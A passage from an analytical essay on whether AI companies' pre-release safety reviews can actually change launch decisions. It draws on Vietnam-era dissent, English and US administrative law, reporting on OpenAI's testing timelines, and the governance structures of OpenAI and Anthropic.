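The experiments lasted for a single session, so they can't show what regular, expected dissent does to a group over several years. For that we have to rely on memoirs. The best-known answer comes from James C. Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked why the doubters inside the US government had so little effect on the war. Part of his answer was what he called the domestication of dissenters, in which colleagues made the doubters feel at home.

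His main example is George Ball, a senior State Department official whose dissent was sincere. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) recounts that Ball warned President Kennedy early on that the proposals he was considering would put 300,000 American soldiers in Vietnam within five years, and that Kennedy told him he was crazy. The number passed 300,000 in 1966. When Ball later voiced doubts under President Johnson, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to state his case from time to time, and then the escalation continued.

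Thomson thought this arrangement suited everyone. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given the case against the war a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another regular doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed such treatment himself. His White House employer used to call him "my favorite dove", which gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

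Ball's situation closely resembles the last row of the table. Everyone knew that he believed his arguments and that making them had become his job. The resemblance doesn't prove that the role weakened him. Johnson had many other reasons to continue the war, and might have dismissed Ball's arguments just as easily if Ball had not had the role. Thomson is also guessing at what Ball felt, and he acknowledges that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

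The dissenters had their own reason to cooperate, which Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. People stop listening to an official who objects too often, so he gives way on one issue to be useful on the next. If he resigned, he would lose even his small chance of preventing something bad. Each concession is sensible by itself, but an official who always saves his influence for a later issue never uses it. His colleagues can also take his continued presence as a sign that the policy is tolerable.

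The government also used its doubters to calm outside critics, which they did well because they shared the critics' worries. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had serious doubts about the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, answering letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergy and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

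An AI company could use its safety staff in the same way without telling them to lie. A researcher who openly worries about a model is more convincing at a conference than a salesperson, and if she says the company takes the risks seriously, she may well believe it. Explaining the company's decisions to critics also leaves her less time to challenge those decisions herself.

### How far this applies to AI companies

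The laboratory participants had little at stake. A student who dislikes a goal is done with it when the session ends, while a safety researcher may believe that a launch will get people hurt. Strong convictions could make her harder to placate with a meeting. But her salary, colleagues she likes and perhaps a large shareholding also give her a motive to believe that the meeting was sincere. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

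They also measured fairness ratings, thoughts and proposed solutions. None of these is a decision to cancel or delay something, and a group can think carefully about both sides and still go ahead. When the Catholic Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, for example, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, even though it had abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983. It heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant. In Spirituality & Health, Nemeth writes that she suspects his criticism led the Church to examine the evidence more closely, but it didn't change the outcome.

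The findings on voice probably apply to AI companies better than the findings on devil's advocates, because how people feel about being heard matters in any workplace. They also bear directly on a kind of testimony that companies like to offer. A red teamer who says that management listened to her is reporting something real, but the students who spoke too late to affect the decision could have said the same. An executive who says that he weighed every objection may be just as sincere, but Johnson's advisers could have said the same about Ball's objections.

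Evidence about the public is thinner. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased their trust in it and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. The increase is reasonable if the audit behind the label was serious. The survey didn't test whether people would have trusted an audit as much if it couldn't have failed the product.

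Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 on whether a safety review raises public trust in an AI product even when the reviewers can't stop its launch. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could describe the same product to several groups of people and tell some of them that it had undergone a safety review. Among those groups, they would vary what the review found and whether the reviewers could have stopped the launch or the company had already fixed the date. If people trusted a reviewed product more regardless of these differences, a company would gain as much public trust from a powerless review as from one that could stop a launch.

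## Checking whether the decision was still open

Someone assessing a review can often find out whether it came too late to change the company's decision to release. They can work out when the company actually made that decision, then compare that date with when the review started and ended and when its findings arrived.

The date on the approval form is a poor guide to when the decision was made, because executives usually sign after the review ends, regardless of what they have already promised. In the invented case, the head of product could have signed the form on Wednesday, the day after she read the red team's report. The paperwork would then show a review followed by a decision, although she had already signed contracts that required delivery on Thursday.

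A company also tends to commit itself gradually, and each promise or payment makes it harder to wait. Anyone judging whether the decision was still open therefore needs to date each step separately and note which findings the company had at the time.

### Traces of commitment

A judge could look for these traces in roughly this order:

| Trace | Where to find its date | How it raises the cost of saying no |
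|---|---|---|
| Announced launch date | Press releases, executives' posts, invitations | A delay becomes public, and people ask what went wrong |
| Customer contracts | Signed agreements, delivery schedules | The company may owe refunds or damages |
| Reserved computing capacity | Orders with cloud providers | The company pays for machines that earn nothing |
| Marketing | Advertising bookings, briefings to journalists | The company has spent money that it can't recover |
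| Staff bonuses tied to launch | Bonus plans, performance targets | The people who handle bad news lose pay if they act on it |
| Notice to investors | Earnings calls, funding presentations | Executives have to correct a forecast and may lose funding |

Announced dates come first because they are public and exact. Contracts tend to bind the company more tightly, but outsiders rarely see them. A director, auditor or regulator can ask for the contracts, and an employee may already know about the bonuses and the computing order.

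None of these traces is conclusive, because a company can use reserved machines for another model, and a contract may let it deliver late without penalty. It is useful to estimate how much each commitment would have cost to reverse on the day a serious finding arrived. Bonuses work differently, since a delay may even save the company money. But an engineer whose pay depends on a June launch has a reason to describe a fault as minor, so executives may never hear how bad it is.

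### Consultation at a formative stage

English courts have long had to decide whether public bodies asked for people's views too late. In 1985 a judge quashed a decision by the London borough of Brent to close two schools because it had not consulted properly, particularly with the parents. He accepted four requirements proposed by Stephen Sedley, a barrister in the case. Lawyers now call them the Gunning principles, after the case. A public body must consult while its proposals are "still at a formative stage", give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time to do so, and conscientiously take their responses into account.

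The UK Supreme Court endorsed all four in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) called it surprising that neither that court nor its predecessor, the House of Lords, had approved them before.

The case concerned relief from council tax, a local tax on households. The national government had cut its funding for this relief by about a tenth. Haringey, another London borough, wrote to the 36,000 households that received the relief to ask for their views on a new scheme. It told them that the cut would reduce the help given to everyone below pension age, and asked in a questionnaire how to share out the loss. Haringey did not mention that it could instead raise the tax, cut services or spend its reserves, though 58 percent of English councils had found other ways to absorb at least part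 of the cut. Lord Wilson wrote that Haringey had presented the reduction as "an accomplished fact", and the court found the consultation unlawful.

Haringey began consulting more than four months before its full council voted, and it exempted disabled people from the reduction partly because of the responses. People could influence the details but not the main choice, which the dates alone would not have revealed. An AI company could similarly ask its red team which safeguards a new model needs, but not whether to release it. The testers might win several improvements, which the company could truthfully list, without being able to affect whether the model launched. Anyone assessing the process should therefore check the instructions the reviewers received as well as the dates.

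Lord Wilson said that consultation should lead to better decisions and avoid leaving people with a sense of injustice. A late hearing can't improve a decision that nobody intends to revisit, but it may still keep people from feeling unjustly treated, as it did for the students who gave their views after the experimenter had set their goal.

These rules apply to public bodies, and even those bodies have no general duty to consult. Lord Reed, who agreed with the result in Moseley, stressed that the requirements of a duty to consult vary greatly between statutes. An AI company does not break English law by ignoring the Gunning principles before a launch, but someone judging its review can still ask the same questions.

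### A contract signed before the assessment

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major actions, but it doesn't tell them what to decide. An agency typically prepares a short assessment first, and a full impact statement if it expects significant effects. The federal appeals court ruling in *Metcalf v. Daley* (9th Cir. 2000) shows how judges can establish that such an assessment came too late.

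The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, kept the right to hunt whales in an 1855 treaty but stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. Once the species had recovered, the tribe asked the government to help it obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission. On March 22, 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose a quota and help manage the hunt. The United States made the proposal that June but withdrew it for lack of votes.

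NOAA had still not published an environmental assessment when a lawyer for two campaign groups complained in June 1997. It issued a draft on August 22, signed a new agreement with the tribe on October 13, and on October 17 published the final assessment, which found that the hunt would have no significant effect. The whaling commission met the next day and approved a quota.

Two of the three judges held that NOAA should have assessed the hunt before making any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". They found that it had made that commitment in the agreement of March 1996, 17 months before the draft assessment. If the assessment had found a significant effect, NOAA would have had to prepare a full impact statement and might have had to break its written promise. The judges thought it highly likely that this prospect had slanted the assessment. They also said NOAA could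 have made its promise conditional on the assessment's result.

The majority relied partly on an earlier case in which the US Forest Service wanted to build a logging road first and assess the timber sales afterward. Once the road existed, sales that had not been worth the cost of a road could look worthwhile. Reserved computing capacity can have the same effect on a launch, because releasing a doubtful model seems cheaper once the company has paid for it.

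Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting, accepted the rule about commitments but thought NOAA was still free to change its mind, because the tribe could not hunt until the commission had approved a quota and NOAA had issued regulations. He wrote that demanding an assessment before anyone knew whether a hunt was possible was like booking the hall and paying the band before the couple had gotten engaged. He would have judged the assessment by its text, in which the majority had identified no error. He also warned that if courts treated written signs of a preference as evidence of bias, officials would move those signs "off the written record into the land of winks and nods".

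That warning applies to AI companies too. Executives who know that judges look for launch dates can stop writing them down. Contracts and computing orders are harder to hide, since the other party has a copy. Kleinfeld's advice to read the assessment itself is sound, but it works best when readers know enough to notice what is missing. Outsiders reading a red-team report often don't.

The court ordered NOAA to prepare a new assessment and said that, in any later challenge, the government would have to prove it had been objective. In December 2002, the Associated Press' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* reported that the same appeals court had rejected an assessment that again found no significant impact. This time the judges objected to its content, including how it dealt with the local whale population. Repeating a review doesn't necessarily undo the effect of an early commitment, though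 the government may have honestly reached the same conclusion twice.

### What counts as an open mind

Neither court expected the people in charge to be neutral. The UK Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling that a public body may present its preferred option if it makes the alternatives clear. The Ninth Circuit said an agency may identify a preferred course before finishing its study, and that the law presumes some institutional bias. An executive therefore doesn't close the decision by telling everyone she hopes to launch in May.

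She can also put May in the schedule. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the whaling agreement from a tentative operating schedule the Forest Service had drawn up in another case. That schedule was not a commitment because the agency could follow or change it as conditions required.

For a company, the difference is mostly one of degree, since it can stop almost any launch if it is willing to pay damages and apologize. But an early commitment raises the level of harm at which stopping seems worthwhile. Suppose a month's delay would cost $1 million before the company announces a date and $10 million afterward, and that launching on time with a certain fault would cost $4 million. Executives who considered only money would delay if they learned of the fault before the announcement, but not if they learned of it afterward. They would delay for a $50 million fault in either case. A review held after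 the announcement can therefore still prevent disasters, but it is too late to delay the launch over some lesser faults that might have justified it earlier.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model. The testers then fitted their evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

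A spokesperson answered that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch was stressful. She said the company had done extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. An anonymous member of the team responsible for the protocol said a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. The spokesperson said OpenAI would allow more time in the future.

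The party is weak evidence because a company can easily cancel one. The launch date matters more, since leaders had set it before they had the results. OpenAI had also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results and advises leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyze them.

However, the anonymous team member said there was a "fallback plan". He said he had seen the problem coming and had agreed with company leaders in April that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. If that is true, the date was fixed but a bad result could still have changed which version OpenAI released, so the testing was not theater in the strict sense. His account would be stronger with a written record from April of which version they had agreed on and what would count as alarming. Even then, one week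 left little time for the testers to find a subtle problem or for the advisers to argue about it.

### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave people to test its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and just days for o3, a newer model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

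Critics also complained that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that its engineers were still changing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that automation had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

A short test can still finish early enough to affect a launch decision. Automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks, and a company that has promised nothing can cancel a launch after five days of testing. Six months of testing can be useless if the company commits to the launch in the first month. Still, short testing windows make it more likely that results will arrive too late to act on. The dispute over checkpoints shows that companies find this hard to avoid, because early testing examines a model that will change and waiting for the finished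 model leaves less time before the launch.

Rules and practices have since changed. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most capable models, which pose what EU law calls systemic risk. It says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Companies must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The chapter asks companies to give these evaluators adequate time. OpenAI (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the code. The company now also requires a safety review before a model can advance from one stage of development to the next.

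A June 2026 US executive order also lets developers voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The delay shows that even a large company can change its launch plans late, although the request came from a government, not from the company's own reviewers.

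A minimum testing period of 20 business days would have addressed much of the complaint about GPT-4o, whose testers had about a quarter of that time. But it wouldn't prevent a company from committing to a release while the tests are still running.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a company reviews a new model for 30 days. On day 5 it announces that the model will go on sale on day 35. The reviewers deliver results on days 10, 20 and 28.

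| Day | Event | Results in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The review begins | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | The company announces a launch on day 35 | 0 of 3 |
| 10 | The first result arrives | 1 of 3 |
| 20 | The second result arrives | 2 of 3 |
| 28 | The third result arrives | 3 of 3 |
| 30 | The review ends and executives approve the launch | 3 of 3 |
| 35 | The model goes on sale | 3 of 3 |

All of the evidence arrived in time for the formal approval on day 30, but after the announcement on day 5. If the announcement was the commitment, the evidence came too late, and so did 25 of the 30 days of review (83 percent).

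The time left for repairs also matters. Suppose the launch is on day 35 and a serious fault takes 14 days to fix. Engineers can repair a fault reported on day 20 by day 34, but they can't repair one reported on day 28 until day 42, so the company would have to postpone the launch, drop the affected feature or release a model it knows to be faulty.

A judge may infer from the dates that the review played no part in choosing the launch date, and that a finding could change it only if it was serious enough to justify a public delay. To conclude that the executives would have launched regardless of the findings, the judge would also need to know whether the announcement mentioned any conditions, what the company had promised its customers, and whether anyone seriously considered waiting when the third result arrived.

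The percentages can also mislead because they give every result the same weight. If the company had waited until day 21 to make its announcement, only one of the three results would have come afterward. But the first two results might concern ordinary bugs, and the last whether the model can help someone break into a hospital's computers. The company would then still have made its announcement before getting the only result that could have stopped the launch.

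It helps to repeat the calculation for each sign of commitment. If the company announced a date on day 5 but signed no contracts until day 29, its executives had all three results before they took on the most expensive obligation. They might still have been fairly free to wait, though doing so would have caused some public embarrassment.

### Planning a launch without fixing it

A company could object that this check counts ordinary planning against it. The company has to reserve machines, train support staff and tell customers what to expect, and it can't do all of that the day after a review ends. Kleinfeld's comparison with a wedding supports part of the objection, since reviewing a model makes little sense before the company knows whether it can build one.

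But a company can plan early and still make the date conditional, as the Ninth Circuit said NOAA could have done with its promise to the Makah. Delaware courts have likewise looked more favorably on some deals with controlling shareholders when they depended from the start on approval by a special committee of directors.

A conditional release date for the invented assistant might read: "We plan to release the assistant on June 12 if our testers find no way to make it reveal another customer's documents. They will report on June 5. If they find a way, we will keep offering the current version and set a new date after they confirm the fault is fixed."

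A company that has kept a launch decision open says in its announcement which finding would cause a delay, when it will know, and what customers will get in the meantime. A phrase such as "subject to safety testing" gives none of these details, and executives can decide afterward that almost any result satisfies it. The company's other commitments have to match the announcement. Its contracts should let customers keep the old version or leave without penalty, and its bonuses should be the same whether the launch happens in June or July.

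OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, contains a general condition of this kind. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It said it would do more testing before any release and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI wrote the condition more than a year before applying it to Astra, so it didn't invent the condition to justify this delay. But "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the decision-maker's judgment.

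A company that adopts conditional dates alone may lose sales, because some customers will prefer a rival that promises a firm date. Conditional dates also don't remove the pressure that builds as hundreds of people work toward a launch. Someone judging whether a condition was real can ask a few customers what the company told them would happen if the review went badly. If the sales staff never mentioned the review, those customers were relying on a firm date, even if the press release called it conditional.

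## Checking who can stop a release and who can overrule the stop

A conditional launch date is only useful if someone can delay the release when the condition isn't met. Suppose the testers of the invented assistant report on June 5 that it still reveals other customers' documents, but the head of product thinks the fault is too rare to matter. The company's rules or habits determine whose view prevails. An assessor can find out by tracing authority from the reviewers to the person with final approval.

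An evaluator can ask who could release the product despite the reviewers' objection, then who could overrule that person, and so on up to someone nobody can overrule. It also helps to ask what happens if the reviewers don't answer. If the launch needs their signature, the company has to wait for them, but if it goes ahead unless they object, the company can avoid an objection by sending more reports than they have time to read.

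### Five kinds of authority

Reviewers can have anything from a right to comment to a veto that nobody can override:

| Authority | What the testers can do | How the launch can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend waiting | The head of product disagrees |
| Advice that she must answer in writing | Make her record her reasons | She writes down a reason, even a poor one |
| Delaying veto | Hold the launch for two weeks | The two weeks pass |
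| Veto open to appeal | Block the launch until the chief executive rules | The chief executive overrules them |
| Final veto | Block the launch for good | They withdraw the objection, or someone changes the rules |

Testers who can only give advice may still persuade the person who decides on the launch, so their review isn't necessarily theater. But they depend entirely on her willingness to listen. Requiring her to answer in writing gives her a reason to be careful. She may postpone the launch rather than sign a statement that she accepts the risk of customers reading each other's files.

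The power to delay a release is stronger when the company is short of time. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them, and a government near the end of its term may drop a bill it no longer has time to pass. A two-week delay could matter just as much to a company whose rival is about to launch. An appeal is less likely to get a fair hearing from a chief executive who chose the launch date than from a committee that had no part in choosing it.

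Companies have a fair reason not to give reviewers a final veto. Reviewers can be wrong, and people whose only job is to prevent harm may give too little weight to what customers lose when a useful product is late. An override therefore doesn't prove that a review is for show. Someone judging the review can next question whoever has the power to overrule it.

### Power within the organization

Formal rights are only part of an office's power. Biddle and colleagues assess ethics offices using strategic contingency theory, which David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971. According to this theory, a unit has power when other units depend on what it does. It needs to meet three conditions, each at least to some degree:

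- It copes with uncertainty that matters to the organization. An ethics office might do this by anticipating how a product will affect people and influencing its design accordingly.
- It is hard to replace, for example because its staff understand both ethics and AI, can work with engineers, and have skills the company couldn't easily find elsewhere.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of other units, and the company's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

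Google's 2019 advisory council did badly on these criteria. Google announced it on March 26 to advise on difficult questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams could have ignored their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people inside and outside the company objected to some of the members.

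Biddle and colleagues judge that closing the council wouldn't have disrupted Google's work even if the council had operated for longer. The council never had a chance to give advice, so nobody can know how Google would have treated it, but the members would have had no way to make Google follow their advice. The employees who objected to the members were in a stronger position because Google needed those employees. Biddle and colleagues say that hard-to-replace workers are among those who can give an ethics office power, by threatening to strike or quit if the company ignores ethical standards.

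The three conditions don't settle whether an office can affect a particular release. Suppose a company's policy forbids any launch without a red-team report, but executives can launch regardless of its findings. Abolishing the red team would disrupt every launch until someone rewrote the policy, so the team would seem central even though executives could ignore its objections. Anyone assessing the office needs to know what happens when it objects, as well as what would happen if it disappeared.

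Biddle and colleagues suggest questions that cover both points. They ask what would go wrong for the company without the office, which projects need its approval, and whether it can refuse approval or demand substantial changes. They also ask whether it has ever done either, whether other units follow its requirements, and whether its members can be fired. An investigator can ask the company these questions or look for answers in charters and records of how the office dealt with other units. Biddle and colleagues don't offer a scoring system because they think the combination of signs that justifies a verdict will vary by case.

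### The chain of authority at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, is OpenAI's main internal reviewer of severe risks. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group reads reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI's "Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

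The group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion, because leadership may decide without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and OpenAI says this keeps perspectives fresh while reappointments provide continuity. The short terms also mean that a member who often objects to leadership needs leadership's approval to stay on.

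The group has more authority over what enters the review than over the release itself, on which it only gives advice. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. These powers matter because a model outside the framework might never face this review. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major deployment decisions. That comes close to a duty to answer in writing, but leadership doesn't have to respond to each recommendation it rejects.

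The board of directors ranks above leadership. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee gained a more specific power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls this corporation, and the committee is now part of the foundation.

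*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general as part of the change. The memorandum gives the committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act on a danger that the thresholds missed, and executives can't defeat its objection just by pointing out that the model passed. As described, this is a veto that the chief executive can't override.

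However, releases don't need the committee's approval, so it can halt one only if it learns about a problem in time and chooses to intervene. Its members may also find it hard to stay detached. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals did, but that many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

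OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce this conflict. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. These arrangements make it more plausible that the committee would use its power. Aprill also noted that companies have to disclose very little about how they are governed, so outsiders can read the rule more easily than they can see how it works in practice.

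### The chain of authority at Anthropic

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The trust has five trustees, who hold no shares in the company. Anthropic says it wanted its directors to have the right incentives to balance investors' interests with its public purpose when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. When announcing the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

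The trust gained power over the board gradually. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), it could choose one of five directors at first and three over time. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes an Anthropic announcement showing that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on April 14, 2026.

The trust soon lost that majority. One of its four appointees resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) analyzed the company's certificate of incorporation. The vacancy left the trust with three of six directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie in most circumstances. No public evidence suggests that the board split this way over a release, but for several months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

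Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors, gives the trust authority to elect and remove a majority of directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker counts four seats filled by the trust and three others.

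The trust's hold on a fourth seat may be weaker than that count suggests. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors directly and nominates a seventh, who could cast the deciding vote. But appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is placing its president, Daniela Amodei, on this committee. If the trust and the founders disagreed about the seventh director, neither could impose its choice.

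Controlling the board also gives the trust at most indirect power over a release. The trust appoints directors and gives advice, while the directors oversee the company, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

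The prospectus doesn't make clear who would decide if these people disagreed about releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, gave such decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. A board can normally overrule its executives under general company law, but that power is harder to use quickly than one written for a named committee and a specific decision.

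Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a release that the chief executive supported. They could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they would have to replace enough directors to form a new majority, which would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which would give it some time. But the examples in loops are transfers of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, so an ordinary product launch may not qualify.

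### Who can dismiss the people who say no

A director may hesitate to use a veto if she expects to lose her seat for it. In the best-known test of a board's authority over an AI company, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but more than 700 employees then threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the firing, OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

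People still disagree about why the board removed Altman. An independent review commissioned by OpenAI later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in a 2024 podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts could both be accurate, because directors can lose trust in an executive partly over what he tells them about safety, even if they aren't trying to stop a particular product.

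The board was not blocking a release, so the episode doesn't show that a safety veto would fail in the same way. Employees who rallied behind Altman might react differently to a two-week delay backed by alarming test results. But the episode does show that the official chain of authority can be incomplete. The board was at the top of OpenAI's organization chart, but the company couldn't function without its staff and needed its investors' money. Employees had the same kind of leverage at Google in 2019, when their objections helped end the advisory council.

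Anyone assessing a company should ask who can remove each person with the power to stop a release or overrule the stop, both formally and in practice. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, so neither the chief executive nor ordinary shareholders can vote out a director who blocks a launch. The Safety Advisory Group has no such protection from the executives it advises. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026 raises a separate question about what more junior staff can safely say.

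Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects them from management, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### Who can rewrite the rule

A company can also keep its reviewers and change what they enforce. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for the model it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

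Anthropic argued that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is serious and may be right, but the original commitment was most valuable in the situation that the exception now covers. A company in a close race has more to lose by pausing than one with a comfortable lead, so it needs a firm rule if it is going to pause at all.

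Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore object to the new version but not veto it. It took effect seven weeks before their appointees became a majority of the board.

OpenAI included its own exception in advance. Under the Preparedness Framework, it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and may adjust its requirements only if three further conditions hold:

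- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

These conditions make the exception easier to check than a general right to reconsider, but OpenAI still judges whether it has met them. Staying above the least careful rival is also a low standard if that rival has almost no safeguards. Changes to the framework follow the same process as release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, subject to the board, so the executive whom the rules are meant to restrain has a large part in writing them.

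A promise to someone outside the company is harder to alter than an internal policy. OpenAI can't drop its October 2025 memorandum with the attorneys general by editing its own policy, although one observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked them to modify it before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's trust is vulnerable in a different way. A supermajority of the company's investors can terminate it, according to a legal paper described in Fortune. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the November offering's registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would require substantial agreement from several groups, so neither route would be easy. The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote in October. A director or regulator who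 can obtain it should read the clauses on ending the trust before those on its purpose.

### The power to say no definitively

Delaware's courts have long dealt with committees that may be unable to refuse a deal. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the others wants a low price, and he can influence the directors who are supposed to negotiate a high one. Companies respond by forming a special committee of independent directors. An executive who wants to launch a model and also decides whether it is safe has a similar conflict of interest.

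In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), the French company Alcatel owned about 43 percent of Lynch and wanted the rest. A committee of independent directors negotiated with it. Alcatel made a final offer of $15.50 a share and told the committee it was ready to take a lower offer directly to the shareholders, and the committee gave in. Delaware's Supreme Court found that the committee had lacked real power to refuse, so Alcatel still had to prove in court that the deal was fair. Alcatel later did so, which shows that a weak review can precede an acceptable decision.

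The court set out what a credible process needs in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the source of the MFW doctrine. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43 percent of M&F Worldwide and offered $24 a share for the rest. It promised from the start not to proceed unless both a special committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved. The committee negotiated the price up to $25, and the shareholders approved.

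The court applied the business judgment rule because of these protections. Under that rule, judges generally don't second-guess directors' decisions. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its own advisers, careful in negotiating, and able "to say no definitively". The shareholders' vote had to be informed and free of coercion. The controller had to make the promise at the start because it could otherwise offer a vote in return for a lower price.

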